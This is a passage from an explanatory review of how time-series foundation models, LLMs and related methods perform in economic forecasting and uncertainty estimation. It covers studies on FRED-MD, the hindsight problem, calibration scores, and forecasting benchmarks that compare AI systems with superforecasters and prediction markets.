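### Results for 120 US series

Carriero and colleagues tested six foundation models on FRED-MD, a standard monthly dataset that includes output, jobs, housing, prices and interest rates. They forecast 120 series up to 12 months ahead, starting from December 1984, then moved forward a month and repeated the process, re-estimating the econometric models each time.

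One of those models was a BVAR covering all the series. Another was a factor model, which condenses the 120 series into one common factor and adds it to an autoregression. The remaining two can capture nonlinear patterns. One is a small neural network that uses the last 12 values of a series, and the other is BART, which adds up the predictions of 250 small decision trees.

The table shows each model's RMSE divided by that of an autoregression with one lag, so 0.95 means a 5% smaller error. The figures are medians across the 120 series for 1985–2019, except in the last column, which gives the ratio for the series on which the model did worst.

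| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| Small neural network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.910 |
| BART | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.011 | 1.023 | 1.420 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
| Moirai (large) | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
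| Moirai 2.0 (small) | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 1.068 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.101 |

The other three foundation models, Lag-Llama, TTM and TimeGPT, were weaker. TimeGPT's median was above 1 at every horizon, and on one series Lag-Llama's error was more than seven times the autoregression's. Among the models released in 2024, only Chronos had a lower median than both the BVAR and the factor model at every horizon, and the differences were small.

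The second-generation models did better than the first. Chronos-2 had the lowest median at every horizon, between 0.020 and 0.033 below the better of the BVAR and the factor model. Moirai 2.0 also improved on its predecessor, and its worst result was much less extreme. But Chronos-2's typical error was only about 5% smaller than the autoregression's at one month and 2% smaller at a year.

The results differ greatly between types of data, which the medians don't show. The next table shows which model had the lowest median ratio in each group of series, among the four econometric models and the original versions of Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM.

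| Group | Best at 1 month | Best at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Output and income | BVAR (0.946) | Chronos, small neural network (0.998) |
| Labor market | Small neural network (0.905) | Chronos, TimesFM (0.990) |
| Housing | TimesFM (0.917) | TimesFM (0.555) |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | Factor model (0.972) | Chronos (0.998) |
| Money and credit | Chronos (0.960) | Chronos (0.988) |
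| Interest and exchange rates | Chronos (0.964) | Factor model (0.969) |
| Prices | Small neural network (0.990) | Chronos, Moirai (0.942) |
| Stock market | Factor model (1.002) | Chronos (1.001) |

For forecasts 12 months ahead, a foundation model came first or tied for first in seven of the eight groups. But outside housing and prices, it led the best econometric model by at most 0.015. The gain on prices may come partly from using a longer history. The small neural network, which looks back 12 months, had a ratio of 0.964 there, compared with 0.990 for the BVAR, which looks back six.

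Results for single indicators varied even more. For payroll growth one month ahead, TimesFM's ratio was 0.82 and the BVAR's was 0.92. For the unemployment rate, TimesFM's was 1.11 and the BVAR's was again 0.92. TimesFM did especially badly on the Federal Reserve's interest rate, with a ratio of 1.23, compared with 0.85 for the BVAR.

Carriero and colleagues also tested whether the models' forecasts of 19 major indicators were significantly more accurate than the autoregression's, using a 10% significance level. One month ahead, the BVAR's were for nine indicators, the factor model's for seven, TimesFM's for six and Moirai's for four.

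In the French GDP study, the chatbots' errors outside the pandemic were about a third smaller than the autoregression's, a much larger lead than any of the medians. But the chatbots had probably trained on news reports of the outcomes, and the study covered only one quarterly series. In the live US test, three of the four LLM agents beat an automatic ARIMA model, but they had newer information. A fairer comparison would give a chatbot and a model such as Chronos-2 the same data on the same day.

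### Correcting a BVAR's errors

Because the foundation models and the BVAR did well on different series, Carriero and colleagues combined them. They first estimated the BVAR and calculated its past errors, then used Moirai or TimesFM to forecast the next error and added this to the BVAR's forecast:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\text{hybrid}}_{t+h} = \hat{y}^{\,\text{BVAR}}_{t+h} + \hat{e}_{t+h}$$

Suppose the BVAR's recent forecasts of payroll growth have been too low, and it now forecasts 0.20%. If the foundation model predicts that this forecast is 0.04 percentage points too low, the hybrid forecast is 0.24%. The correction helps only if the BVAR's errors still contain a pattern.

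At one month, combining the BVAR with Moirai lowered its median ratio from 0.983 to 0.973, and combining it with TimesFM lowered it to 0.980. At 12 months, the hybrids had almost no advantage. Their main benefit was limiting the foundation models' worst failures. The highest one-month ratio for any series fell from 1.436 to 1.139 for Moirai and from 1.482 to 1.150 for TimesFM.

Carriero and colleagues say the short-term gain arises because the two kinds of model make nearly unrelated errors. Their evidence is the correlation between the models' accuracy ratios across the 120 series, which for the BVAR and TimesFM was 0.07 at one month and 0.59 at six months. The low one-month correlation shows that the models did poorly on different series, but they could still have made similar errors in the same months, such as overpredicting payrolls.

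Chronos-2 alone had a lower median than either hybrid at every horizon, and its worst ratio was lower too. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the hybrid approach gives the most robust and accurate forecasts. A BVAR combined with Chronos-2 might do better still, but the published hybrids use only the older models.

### Tailoring a model to economic data

A researcher can also fine-tune a foundation model by training it further on the kind of data it will forecast. Carriero and colleagues fine-tuned TimesFM and Moirai, updating fewer than about 10 million of each model's parameters to avoid overfitting the small dataset. Fine-tuning took about ten hours per model on one graphics processor and improved accuracy only slightly.

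The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, fine-tuned a model on its large collection of macroeconomic data. *BISTRO*, the article that introduces the model, reports that it performs well against traditional benchmarks and anticipated how persistent and widespread the 2021 inflation surge would be. The inflation result is encouraging, but it comes from one episode that the researchers chose knowing how it had turned out.

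The Czech National Bank's machine-learning nowcast uses a random forest that combines 1,000 simple models, not a language model. Since the bank began using it in 2023, its average error for quarterly GDP has been 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

### How much hindsight the numerical models have

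Models trained on numbers can have look-ahead bias too. Carriero and colleagues' main test ends in 2019, and all the foundation models came out in 2024 or later. The training data for Moirai, Lag-Llama and TTM included an archive that contains much of FRED-MD, so these models may have trained on some of the outcomes in the test.

Carriero and colleagues estimated the BVAR and the factor model on data through 2022 to give them an advantage similar to that of the foundation models, which would have been too difficult and costly to retrain on older data. The BVAR and the factor model then beat the autoregression on most series at every horizon and were much more accurate than the foundation models.

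This shows how valuable hindsight can be, but not how much of it the foundation models used. With 120 series and six lags, a BVAR has 721 coefficients per equation, so estimating them on the test period fits them closely to what happened then. The same data were a tiny part of Moirai's training set of 27 billion observations. In the earlier study of share returns by Chen and colleagues, training on later data did not reliably make foundation models more accurate.

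TimesFM's success with housing is the most suspicious result. It predicted the 2007–2009 collapse in home construction almost perfectly a year ahead, while the BVAR and the factor model reacted late. Carriero and colleagues point out that TimesFM's training data covered those years, but their paper does not list FRED-MD among that data. Moirai trained on much of FRED-MD, yet its 12-month ratio for housing was 0.871, about the same as the BVAR's 0.862. Direct recall of the series therefore doesn't fully explain TimesFM's advantage.

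The results from the pandemic period are also inconclusive. From 2020 to 2022, excluding forecasts made between March and June 2020, all the models did less well against the autoregression. Moirai and Chronos performed about as well as the BVAR and the factor model, but their training data included the pandemic.

### Does training on text help with numbers?

Some forecasting systems are built around an LLM already trained on text. Extra layers convert a numerical series into input for the LLM and convert its output into a forecast. Their designers hope that the LLM's ability to recognize patterns in language carries over to numbers.

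*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. The researchers took three such systems and made three versions of each:

- One had no LLM, so the converted series went straight to the final layer.
- One replaced the LLM with a single attention layer, which compares the tokens and weighs how relevant they are to one another.
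- One replaced it with a single transformer block, the basic unit from which LLMs are built.

The replacement parts started with random parameters, so they contained nothing learned from text. The researchers kept the rest of each system and trained it along with the new part. If language training helped, these versions should have been less accurate. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, accuracy stayed the same or improved, and smaller models trained from scratch could beat pre-trained LLMs with less computation.

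Xu and colleagues consider the evidence mixed overall. They warn that an experiment can't isolate the value of the language training if it also changes the preprocessing or the effort spent on tuning. The 2024 study avoided part of this problem by leaving the other components in place. Xu and colleagues also want researchers to compare such systems with purpose-built numerical forecasters, because a system can beat another version of itself and still forecast poorly.

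The ablation tested only systems that receive numbers, so it does not show that LLMs are useless to forecasters for reading the news. Its results also don't apply to models such as Chronos, which are trained on numerical data.

### Training on a simulated economy

Macroeconomists have only a few hundred quarters of data, far too few to train a transformer from scratch. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2026) made up for the shortage with data generated by a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. A DSGE model is a set of equations describing how households, firms and the central bank respond to one another and to shocks, such as a sudden change in productivity. They modified a well-known version by Smets and Wouters to produce more extreme shocks and changes in volatility.

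Their method has four steps:

1. They estimated the DSGE model on US data from 1947 to 1959. This gave them a range of plausible values for each of its parameters.
2. They drew 10,000 sets of values from that range and simulated 1,000 quarters with each, which produced 10 million quarters of artificial data on seven variables.
3. They divided each variable's range into ten bins that held about equal numbers of training observations, and used the bin numbers as tokens.
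4. They trained a small transformer for each variable to predict its next bin from the last four quarters of all seven. Each training batch contained 90% simulated data and 10% real data from 1960 to 2017.

Each of the seven variables has its own transformer, because predicting them all together would have required a vocabulary of $10^7$ combinations. The baseline network has about 52,000 parameters and trains in minutes on an ordinary computer.

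The training software chooses parameters $\vartheta$ to minimize

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[-\log p_\vartheta(z_{t+1} \mid z_{1:t})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}\left[-\log p_\vartheta(z_{t+1} \mid z_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $z_{t+1}$ is the bin that occurs next, and $\alpha$, the weight on real data, is 0.1. Chib and colleagues rejected the more usual method of pre-training on simulations and then fine-tuning on real data, because 231 real quarters would hardly change a model already trained on millions of simulated ones.

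They compared the transformers with a conventional vector autoregression (VAR) with four lags, over the 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025. The table shows how often each method picked the right bin and the average probability it gave to the bin that occurred, calculated from the published log scores as a geometric mean. Guessing would give 10%.

| Variable | VAR, correct quarters | Transformer, correct quarters | VAR, average probability | Transformer, average probability |
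|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2 | 4 | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| Consumption growth | 5 | 6 | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Investment growth | 5 | 5 | 4.7% | 11.6% |
| Wage growth | 4 | 4 | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| Hours worked | 25 | 25 | 63.1% | 49.9% |
| Inflation | 6 | 6 | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| Interest rate | 15 | 22 | 20.4% | 41.9% |

For every variable, the transformer predicted the correct bin in at least as many quarters as the VAR, and for five of the seven it gave higher probabilities to the actual outcomes. But for output and consumption growth it was barely better than guessing. It led the VAR there mostly because the VAR was often confident in the wrong bin and so did much worse than guessing. The transformer's clearest success was the interest rate, but interest rates often stay in the same range for years, so a forecast of no change would be a useful additional benchmark.

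The VAR is also fairly easy to beat, since it has many coefficients to estimate from limited data. Beating a BVAR would be stronger evidence that the simulated data add something ordinary statistical methods do not.

When Chib and colleagues reversed the mix to 90% real data, the average probability fell for six of the seven variables, including a drop from 42% to 30% for the interest rate. They attribute the decline to overfitting. Hours worked was the exception, perhaps because the DSGE model describes that variable poorly. The transformer still beat the VAR on probabilities for five of the seven variables when it used 20 bins or a network twice as deep.

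This study has a major advantage over the tests of chatbots and foundation models because its transformer trained on no real data from after the third quarter of 2017. Its parameters therefore contain no record of the pandemic or the inflation surge. The researchers knew about both when they designed the model, but that is a much smaller source of look-ahead bias.

### Scoring what managers say

The other alternative to direct prompting uses an LLM's ability to read, with its scores for many documents going into a statistical model.

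Chicago Booth Review's *A New Tool for Predicting Economic Growth* (2025) describes a score that Jha, Qian, Weber and Yang built from earnings calls, where managers discuss their company's results and prospects with investors. Surveying many managers is expensive, but their public remarks are already available. The researchers collected more than 120,000 transcripts from over 5,500 US companies, covering 2006 to 2023.

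They gave each transcript to GPT-3.5 Turbo and told it to act as a financial expert. They asked how the company expected optimism about the US economy to change. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose one of five answers, from "decrease substantially" to "increase substantially", and the researchers converted the answer to a number. They also read about 1,000 transcripts themselves to check the model's answers. If $s_{it}$ is the score for company $i$ in quarter $t$, the national score is the average over the $N_t$ calls in that quarter:

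$$S_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} s_{it}$$

A high score tended to be followed by strong growth in inflation-adjusted GDP the next quarter, and the relationship lasted about a year. The score also predicted industrial production, employment and wages up to ten quarters ahead. For individual industries, the average score predicted output for up to four years. In the short run, the national score was a stronger predictor of GDP than the SPF.

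The researchers therefore tested the score for predictive power, not just as a description of what managers said. But a significant relationship over the whole sample is weaker evidence than a low forecast error. The standard regression for such a test is

$$y_{t+h} = a + b\,S_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

where $y_{t+h}$ is growth $h$ quarters later. If a researcher estimates $b$ from all the data through 2023, the result includes quarters that a forecaster in 2015 could not have known about. A proper forecast test would re-estimate the equation each quarter using only earlier data. Chicago Booth Review reports how strong and lasting the relationships were, but gives no forecast errors to compare with those of the GDP nowcasts.

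The sample also covers only 72 quarters of GDP, and two deep recessions probably have a large influence on the results. Having thousands of calls per quarter makes the score more precise but doesn't add any GDP outcomes.

Look-ahead bias may also affect the scores, because most of the calls took place before GPT-3.5's training text ended. To test this, the researchers removed names, dates and other identifying details from 10% of the transcripts, about 170 per quarter. The score from these transcripts was still significantly correlated with the next quarter's GDP and strongly predicted production, employment and wages.

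This makes it less likely that the result depends entirely on the model recognizing companies and dates. It doesn't rule out hindsight, because a later model, GPT-4o, could often identify the company and quarter from masked calls. Comparing the size of the relationship before and after masking in the same transcripts would be more informative. If it stayed the same, the masked details probably contributed little. Scores from Meta's Llama 3 gave similar results, so the finding isn't specific to one model, but Llama 3's training data also included text from after most of the calls.

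### Why firms raise their prices

Bank of England staff regularly visit companies and write reports on what they hear, which are not available to the public. *Artificial intelligence meets business intelligence* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Rawat, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score these reports for changes in the prices firms charge. There are 66,820 reports from January 2005 to September 2026. To save money, the researchers used a random third of those through 2025 and all of those from 2026, about 24,000 in total.

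For each report, GPT-5.4 estimates how much the firm's prices have changed over the past three to 12 months and how much the firm expects them to change over the next three to 12, compared with normal conditions. It then divides the score among six causes:

- direct energy costs
- other input costs that reach the firm through its suppliers
- labor costs
- demand
- changes in profit margins
- responses to competitors' prices

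A remainder covers anything the report does not explain. The prompt lets the model count a cause only if the report explicitly links it to the firm's prices. If a manager mentions a large pay rise but doesn't say it affected prices, labor costs get a score of zero.

The average score for past price changes closely follows UK consumer price inflation, though it varies more from month to month. Buckmann and colleagues rescaled the score to match inflation before plotting the two together, so the similar timing of their movements is more informative than the similar size, which is not evidence of accuracy.

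The score also closely matches those Bank staff assign by hand, and it sometimes changes direction sooner, as in 2016 and 2021. The model may pick up details in the text that the staff's single number doesn't capture. Or, because GPT-5.4 was trained on text about the inflation surge, it may give more weight to early signs of it in reports from 2021. Reports written after the model's release don't have this problem.

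The breakdown by cause gives information that an inflation figure cannot. It attributes the weak price pressure during the global financial crisis mainly to low demand. In the latest reports, it shows marked cost increases after the conflict in the Middle East, though so far these are less widespread and persistent than those of 2022.

Buckmann and colleagues use the scores to describe and explain firms' pricing, not to forecast inflation. Adding the score for expected prices to a standard inflation model would test whether it reduces forecast errors. The staff's own scores would be the natural benchmark, because the Bank already has them.

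## Can they say how uncertain their forecasts are?

A central bank that forecasts inflation of 2.5% also needs to know whether 4% is a remote possibility or a serious risk. Most of the tests so far asked LLMs for a single number. A density forecast instead gives probabilities for a range of outcomes. According to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), the Bank of England has published density forecasts of inflation since 1997 as fan charts, whose shaded bands widen further into the future. Researchers can get something similar from LLMs in four ways, but the results do not all measure the same thing.

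### Four ways to measure uncertainty

The simplest way to get an uncertainty estimate from a model is to prompt it for a range, several percentiles or the probability of an event, such as inflation above 3%. The model generates these numbers in the same way as any other text, so events it gives an 80% probability will not necessarily happen 80% of the time.

Researchers can also run the same prompt many times and measure how much the answers vary. Token probabilities give similar information more directly. If the model answers without reasoning first, multiplying the probabilities of "2", the decimal point and "1" gives the chance that it writes 2.1. Over repeated runs at a temperature of 1, the share of runs that answer 2.1 would approach the same figure. If the model reasons first, these probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run. Once that reasoning has reached a forecast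 of 2.1%, the probability of writing 2.1 may be close to 100%.

The fourth way is to compare several models, which shows how much their answers differ because of their training and design. But even models from different companies can give similar answers. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same past returns and asked them where the stock market was heading. The two models' answers had a correlation of 0.78.

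Agreement among a model's repeated answers does not measure how certain its economic forecast is. A model asked a hundred times for the chance that a coin lands heads should answer 50% every time, even though the outcome is completely uncertain. Researchers can also make the answers agree more by lowering the temperature, which adds no information about inflation. In the hourly test of GPT-4 Turbo, Alam and colleagues found that the forecasts were more spread out in the live period than in the backtest, although inflation had become much steadier. This was probably because the model had little information about recent months.

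Disagreement among forecasters is not the same as uncertainty either. Suppose forecaster $i$ expects inflation of $\mu_i$ and gives a distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Averaging the distributions of $N$ forecasters gives a combined distribution with variance

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the $\mu_i$. Disagreement is only the second term. If two forecasters both expect 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, they agree completely and the combined standard deviation is 1 point. If one expects 1.5% and the other 2.5%, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, they disagree but the combined figure is only about 0.5. The narrow spread of the simulated ECB panel therefore said little about the risks to euro area inflation.

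### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To measure this, researchers usually sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ forecasts, with an average probability of $\bar{p}_k$, and the event happened in a share $\bar{o}_k$ of the cases, the expected calibration error is

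$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left|\bar{p}_k - \bar{o}_k\right|$$

A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. If inflation rises in half of all months, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of a rise is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which months are more likely to see one. Xu and colleagues say the aim is to produce distributions that are as narrow as possible while remaining calibrated.

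The Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared difference between the probability $p_j$ and the outcome $o_j$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(p_j - o_j)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.24, while one who says 100% has an expected score of 0.40. Both predict that the event will happen, so counting correct predictions would not distinguish them.

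For a range, the equivalent of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. In the made-up example below, a model gives an 80% interval for year-over-year inflation in each of ten quarters.

| Quarter | 80% interval (%) | Outcome (%) | Distance outside (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 2.5 | – |
| 2 | 2.2 to 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 3.1 | 2.9 | – |
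| 4 | 2.6 to 3.2 | 3.0 | – |
| 5 | 2.6 to 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2.9 to 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 2.5 to 3.1 | 2.6 | – |
| 8 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 2.8 | – |
| 9 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 to 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

The model is overconfident, because its 80% intervals contain only five of the ten outcomes. If its errors follow a normal distribution, an interval that contains half of them extends 0.67 standard deviations either side of the center, and one that contains 80% extends 1.28. The intervals should therefore be about 1.9 times as wide. When each is widened from 0.6 to 1.14 points, they contain eight of the ten outcomes.

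A model could get perfect coverage by making its intervals absurdly wide. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss a share $\alpha$ of outcomes, the score for outcome $y$ is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0)$$

For 80% intervals, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score. The original intervals average 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. The wider ones average 1.14 + 0.16 = 1.3, which is better despite the extra width.

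Ten quarters are very few for such a test. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss five or more of ten independent outcomes about 3% of the time, and these outcomes are not independent, because year-over-year inflation rates in neighboring quarters share nine months of price changes. To test a full density forecast, economists check where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution, as a percentile. Over many periods, the percentiles of a well-calibrated forecast should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* points out that repeating the usual tests whenever new data arrive makes false alarms more likely. It also notes that there is relatively little evidence on the calibration of density forecasts from the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. The human benchmark is therefore less well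 established than for single-number forecasts.

### Ranges for economic quantities

No study appears to have scored an LLM's stated density forecasts for GDP growth or for inflation in normal times. The French GDP study collected confidence scores and probabilities of a contraction, but in a backtest. In *Experimenting with Large Language Models for Inflation Forecasting in Colombia*, Garavito-Acosta, Martinez-Rivera and colleagues (2026) have begun asking GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each day to forecast Colombian inflation over the next 24 months. They examine how the spread of the forecasts changes as the models get more information, but have too few outcomes to measure accuracy.

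The closest study to a test on ordinary economic data used stock returns. Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of a US stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. They gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each stock, without its name or the dates. They then asked for the return it expected next month, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

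GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained 76.9% of the actual returns. In an earlier survey of chief financial officers, the executives' 80% intervals contained only 36%. But the executives were forecasting the whole stock market, while GPT-4o was forecasting single stocks and was given a table of past returns. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of that table as the interval would have contained 79.0% of the returns. So the result may only show that GPT-4o can estimate percentiles from a list of numbers. That is still useful, because many people give ranges that are far too narrow.

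GPT-4o's expected returns were much worse than its ranges. They averaged 2.2% a month, compared with 1.4% for the returns in the prompts and about 1.1% for the actual returns. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank ten stocks by their likely return over the coming week, based on the previous 12 weeks. It put more than ten times as much weight on the latest week's return as on the week before's, compared with about three times for human participants in the same contests. Returns over such short periods tend to reverse, so the stocks it ranked higher tended to do slightly worse. GPT-4o gave these rankings an average confidence of 0.73 out of 1, and taking its confidence into account did not make the forecasts more accurate.

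Newer models did worse when they had to estimate a range from news reports. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models could search about 320,000 news articles. About a quarter of the questions were about business, finance and technology, including one on the silver market's supply deficit in 2025.

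No model's intervals reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. The models gave wider intervals when their central estimates were further off, so the widths partly reflected how hard the questions were, but the intervals were still too narrow. The agents in the live US test made a similar mistake by predicting surprises that were too large.

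Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, the range that includes most inflation and growth rates, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko don't report results for economic questions separately, so this is only weak evidence that the models might do better on inflation than they did overall.

Coverage also depended on the prompt. When the prompt stated no confidence level, GPT-5.4's intervals covered 68% of the answers and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 67%. Asking for 90% intervals raised these figures to 75% and 74%. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but did not help GPT-5.1.

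### When rapid growth stops

Coverage measures how often outcomes fall outside a forecast range but not how far outside, and a rare miss can be enormous. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied forecasts of series that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop. Their economic examples were consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation and house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas from the end of 2005. The models received the past numbers without labels and forecast five percentiles of future values, from the 10th to the 90th.

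Merrill and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect adds up Brier scores for every possible threshold. If $F(z)$ is the probability the model gives to an outcome of at most $z$, and $\mathbb{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at or above the actual outcome $y$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

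They then compared each model's accuracy with its score on an index of general capability. The rank correlation was −0.59 for hyperinflation and −0.67 for house prices three years ahead, so more capable models tended to give worse density forecasts. In a simulated epidemic, the more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which pushed their upper percentiles far above the actual outcome but hardly moved their lower ones.

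A Brier score for a single threshold can miss this. Suppose two models both give a 90% chance that prices will at least double, but one puts its 90th percentile at a tenfold increase and the other at a millionfold increase. Both get the same Brier score on the doubling question. In forecasts of a computer strategy game, the more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but worse CRPS values on the matching numerical questions at the longest horizon.

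Merrill and colleagues chose the hyperinflation and housing episodes because the trend had broken, so the results don't show how often models would fail this badly in practice. The pattern also appeared in 1,339 measles outbreaks that they had not selected this way, but it reversed for series that grew in a straight line before falling, where more capable models did better. A price level in hyperinflation can grow exponentially for years, while an annual inflation rate of 3% normally does not. The finding is therefore a warning about extreme episodes and doesn't show that newer models give worse ranges for ordinary inflation.

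### Intervals from past errors

A forecaster can estimate uncertainty from the model's past errors instead of relying on the model's own statement. If past forecasts missed by more than 0.5 points one time in five, an interval of 0.5 points either side of the new forecast should contain the actual outcome about 80% of the time, provided that future errors resemble past ones. Statistical methods such as bootstrapping, which resamples the data to create many artificial samples, refine this idea.

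*LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (2025) used bootstrapping to produce 95% intervals for consumer price forecasts that draw on online text. The intervals contained the actual value as often as intended and were fairly short. The LLM helped with the forecasts, but the uncertainty estimates came from bootstrapping. This approach needs a record of past errors, and errors from a backtest may be too small if the model had memorized the outcomes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues' argument about memory therefore also applies to calibration, because a model that has memorized a past inflation rate can give a narrow range that still contains it.

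### Prophet Arena

There is far more evidence on yes-or-no questions, mostly from prediction markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that collects questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model receives the same news summaries and the current market price, then gives a probability for each possible outcome. The table covers 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025. The market's forecast is the probability implied by its price.

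| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

All five models were better calibrated than the market, and GPT-5's probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average. But only GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market, and the difference was well within the statistical error. Since the models could see the market price, a model that repeated it would have tied with the market. Betting on GPT-5's forecasts would have returned about 94 cents for every dollar bet.

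These results provide little evidence about economic forecasting, because 76% of the events were about sports and economic questions were part of the 9% classed as "other". Yang and colleagues report that the overall pattern held when they reweighted the events toward a more even mix.

Models were much less well calibrated on another benchmark based on Kalshi questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found calibration errors between 0.12 and 0.40 in five leading models, and more reasoning made calibration worse. Prophet Arena's models may have had an easier task because they could use the market price as a starting point. Calibration therefore depends on the information a model is given, and a good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

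Yang and colleagues also tested the models' recall of 100 events from before each model's knowledge cutoff. The models had the option of answering that they did not recognize an event. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it reported recognizing. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognizing events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about politics and weather was wrong. Some answers were only roughly right. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the correct number-one song for a week in July 2023 but gave a chart date two days later than the one in the question.

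### ForecastBench and human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The institute takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases such as FRED. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind.

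In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, predicted that AI would catch up with them in November 2026.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". The test for Cassi AI's system had a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a modest gap in either direction. In addition, the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so they and the newest systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully. The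 objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, compared the systems' forecasts with the market prices they had been given. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better once Dominus adjusted for the number of tests. The two that came closest were one of Cassi AI's systems and the superforecasters' median, so a system could match the superforecasters without beating the market.

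ForecastBench's scores also combine questions about economic statistics with questions about wars, share prices and Wikipedia pages. Forecasters have given the probability of an event, not a distribution, so the scores would not reveal the problem with extreme forecasts that Merrill and colleagues found. The institute planned to add percentile questions and a new round of superforecaster predictions in fall 2026.

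### False memories and distance from the market

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested whether memory errors like those in Prophet Arena are associated with worse forecasts. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1,300 Polymarket questions that had been settled by the start of 2025. Each model reported whether it remembered the event and, if so, what happened. The models also gave probabilities, without web search, for 1,350 questions that were still open.

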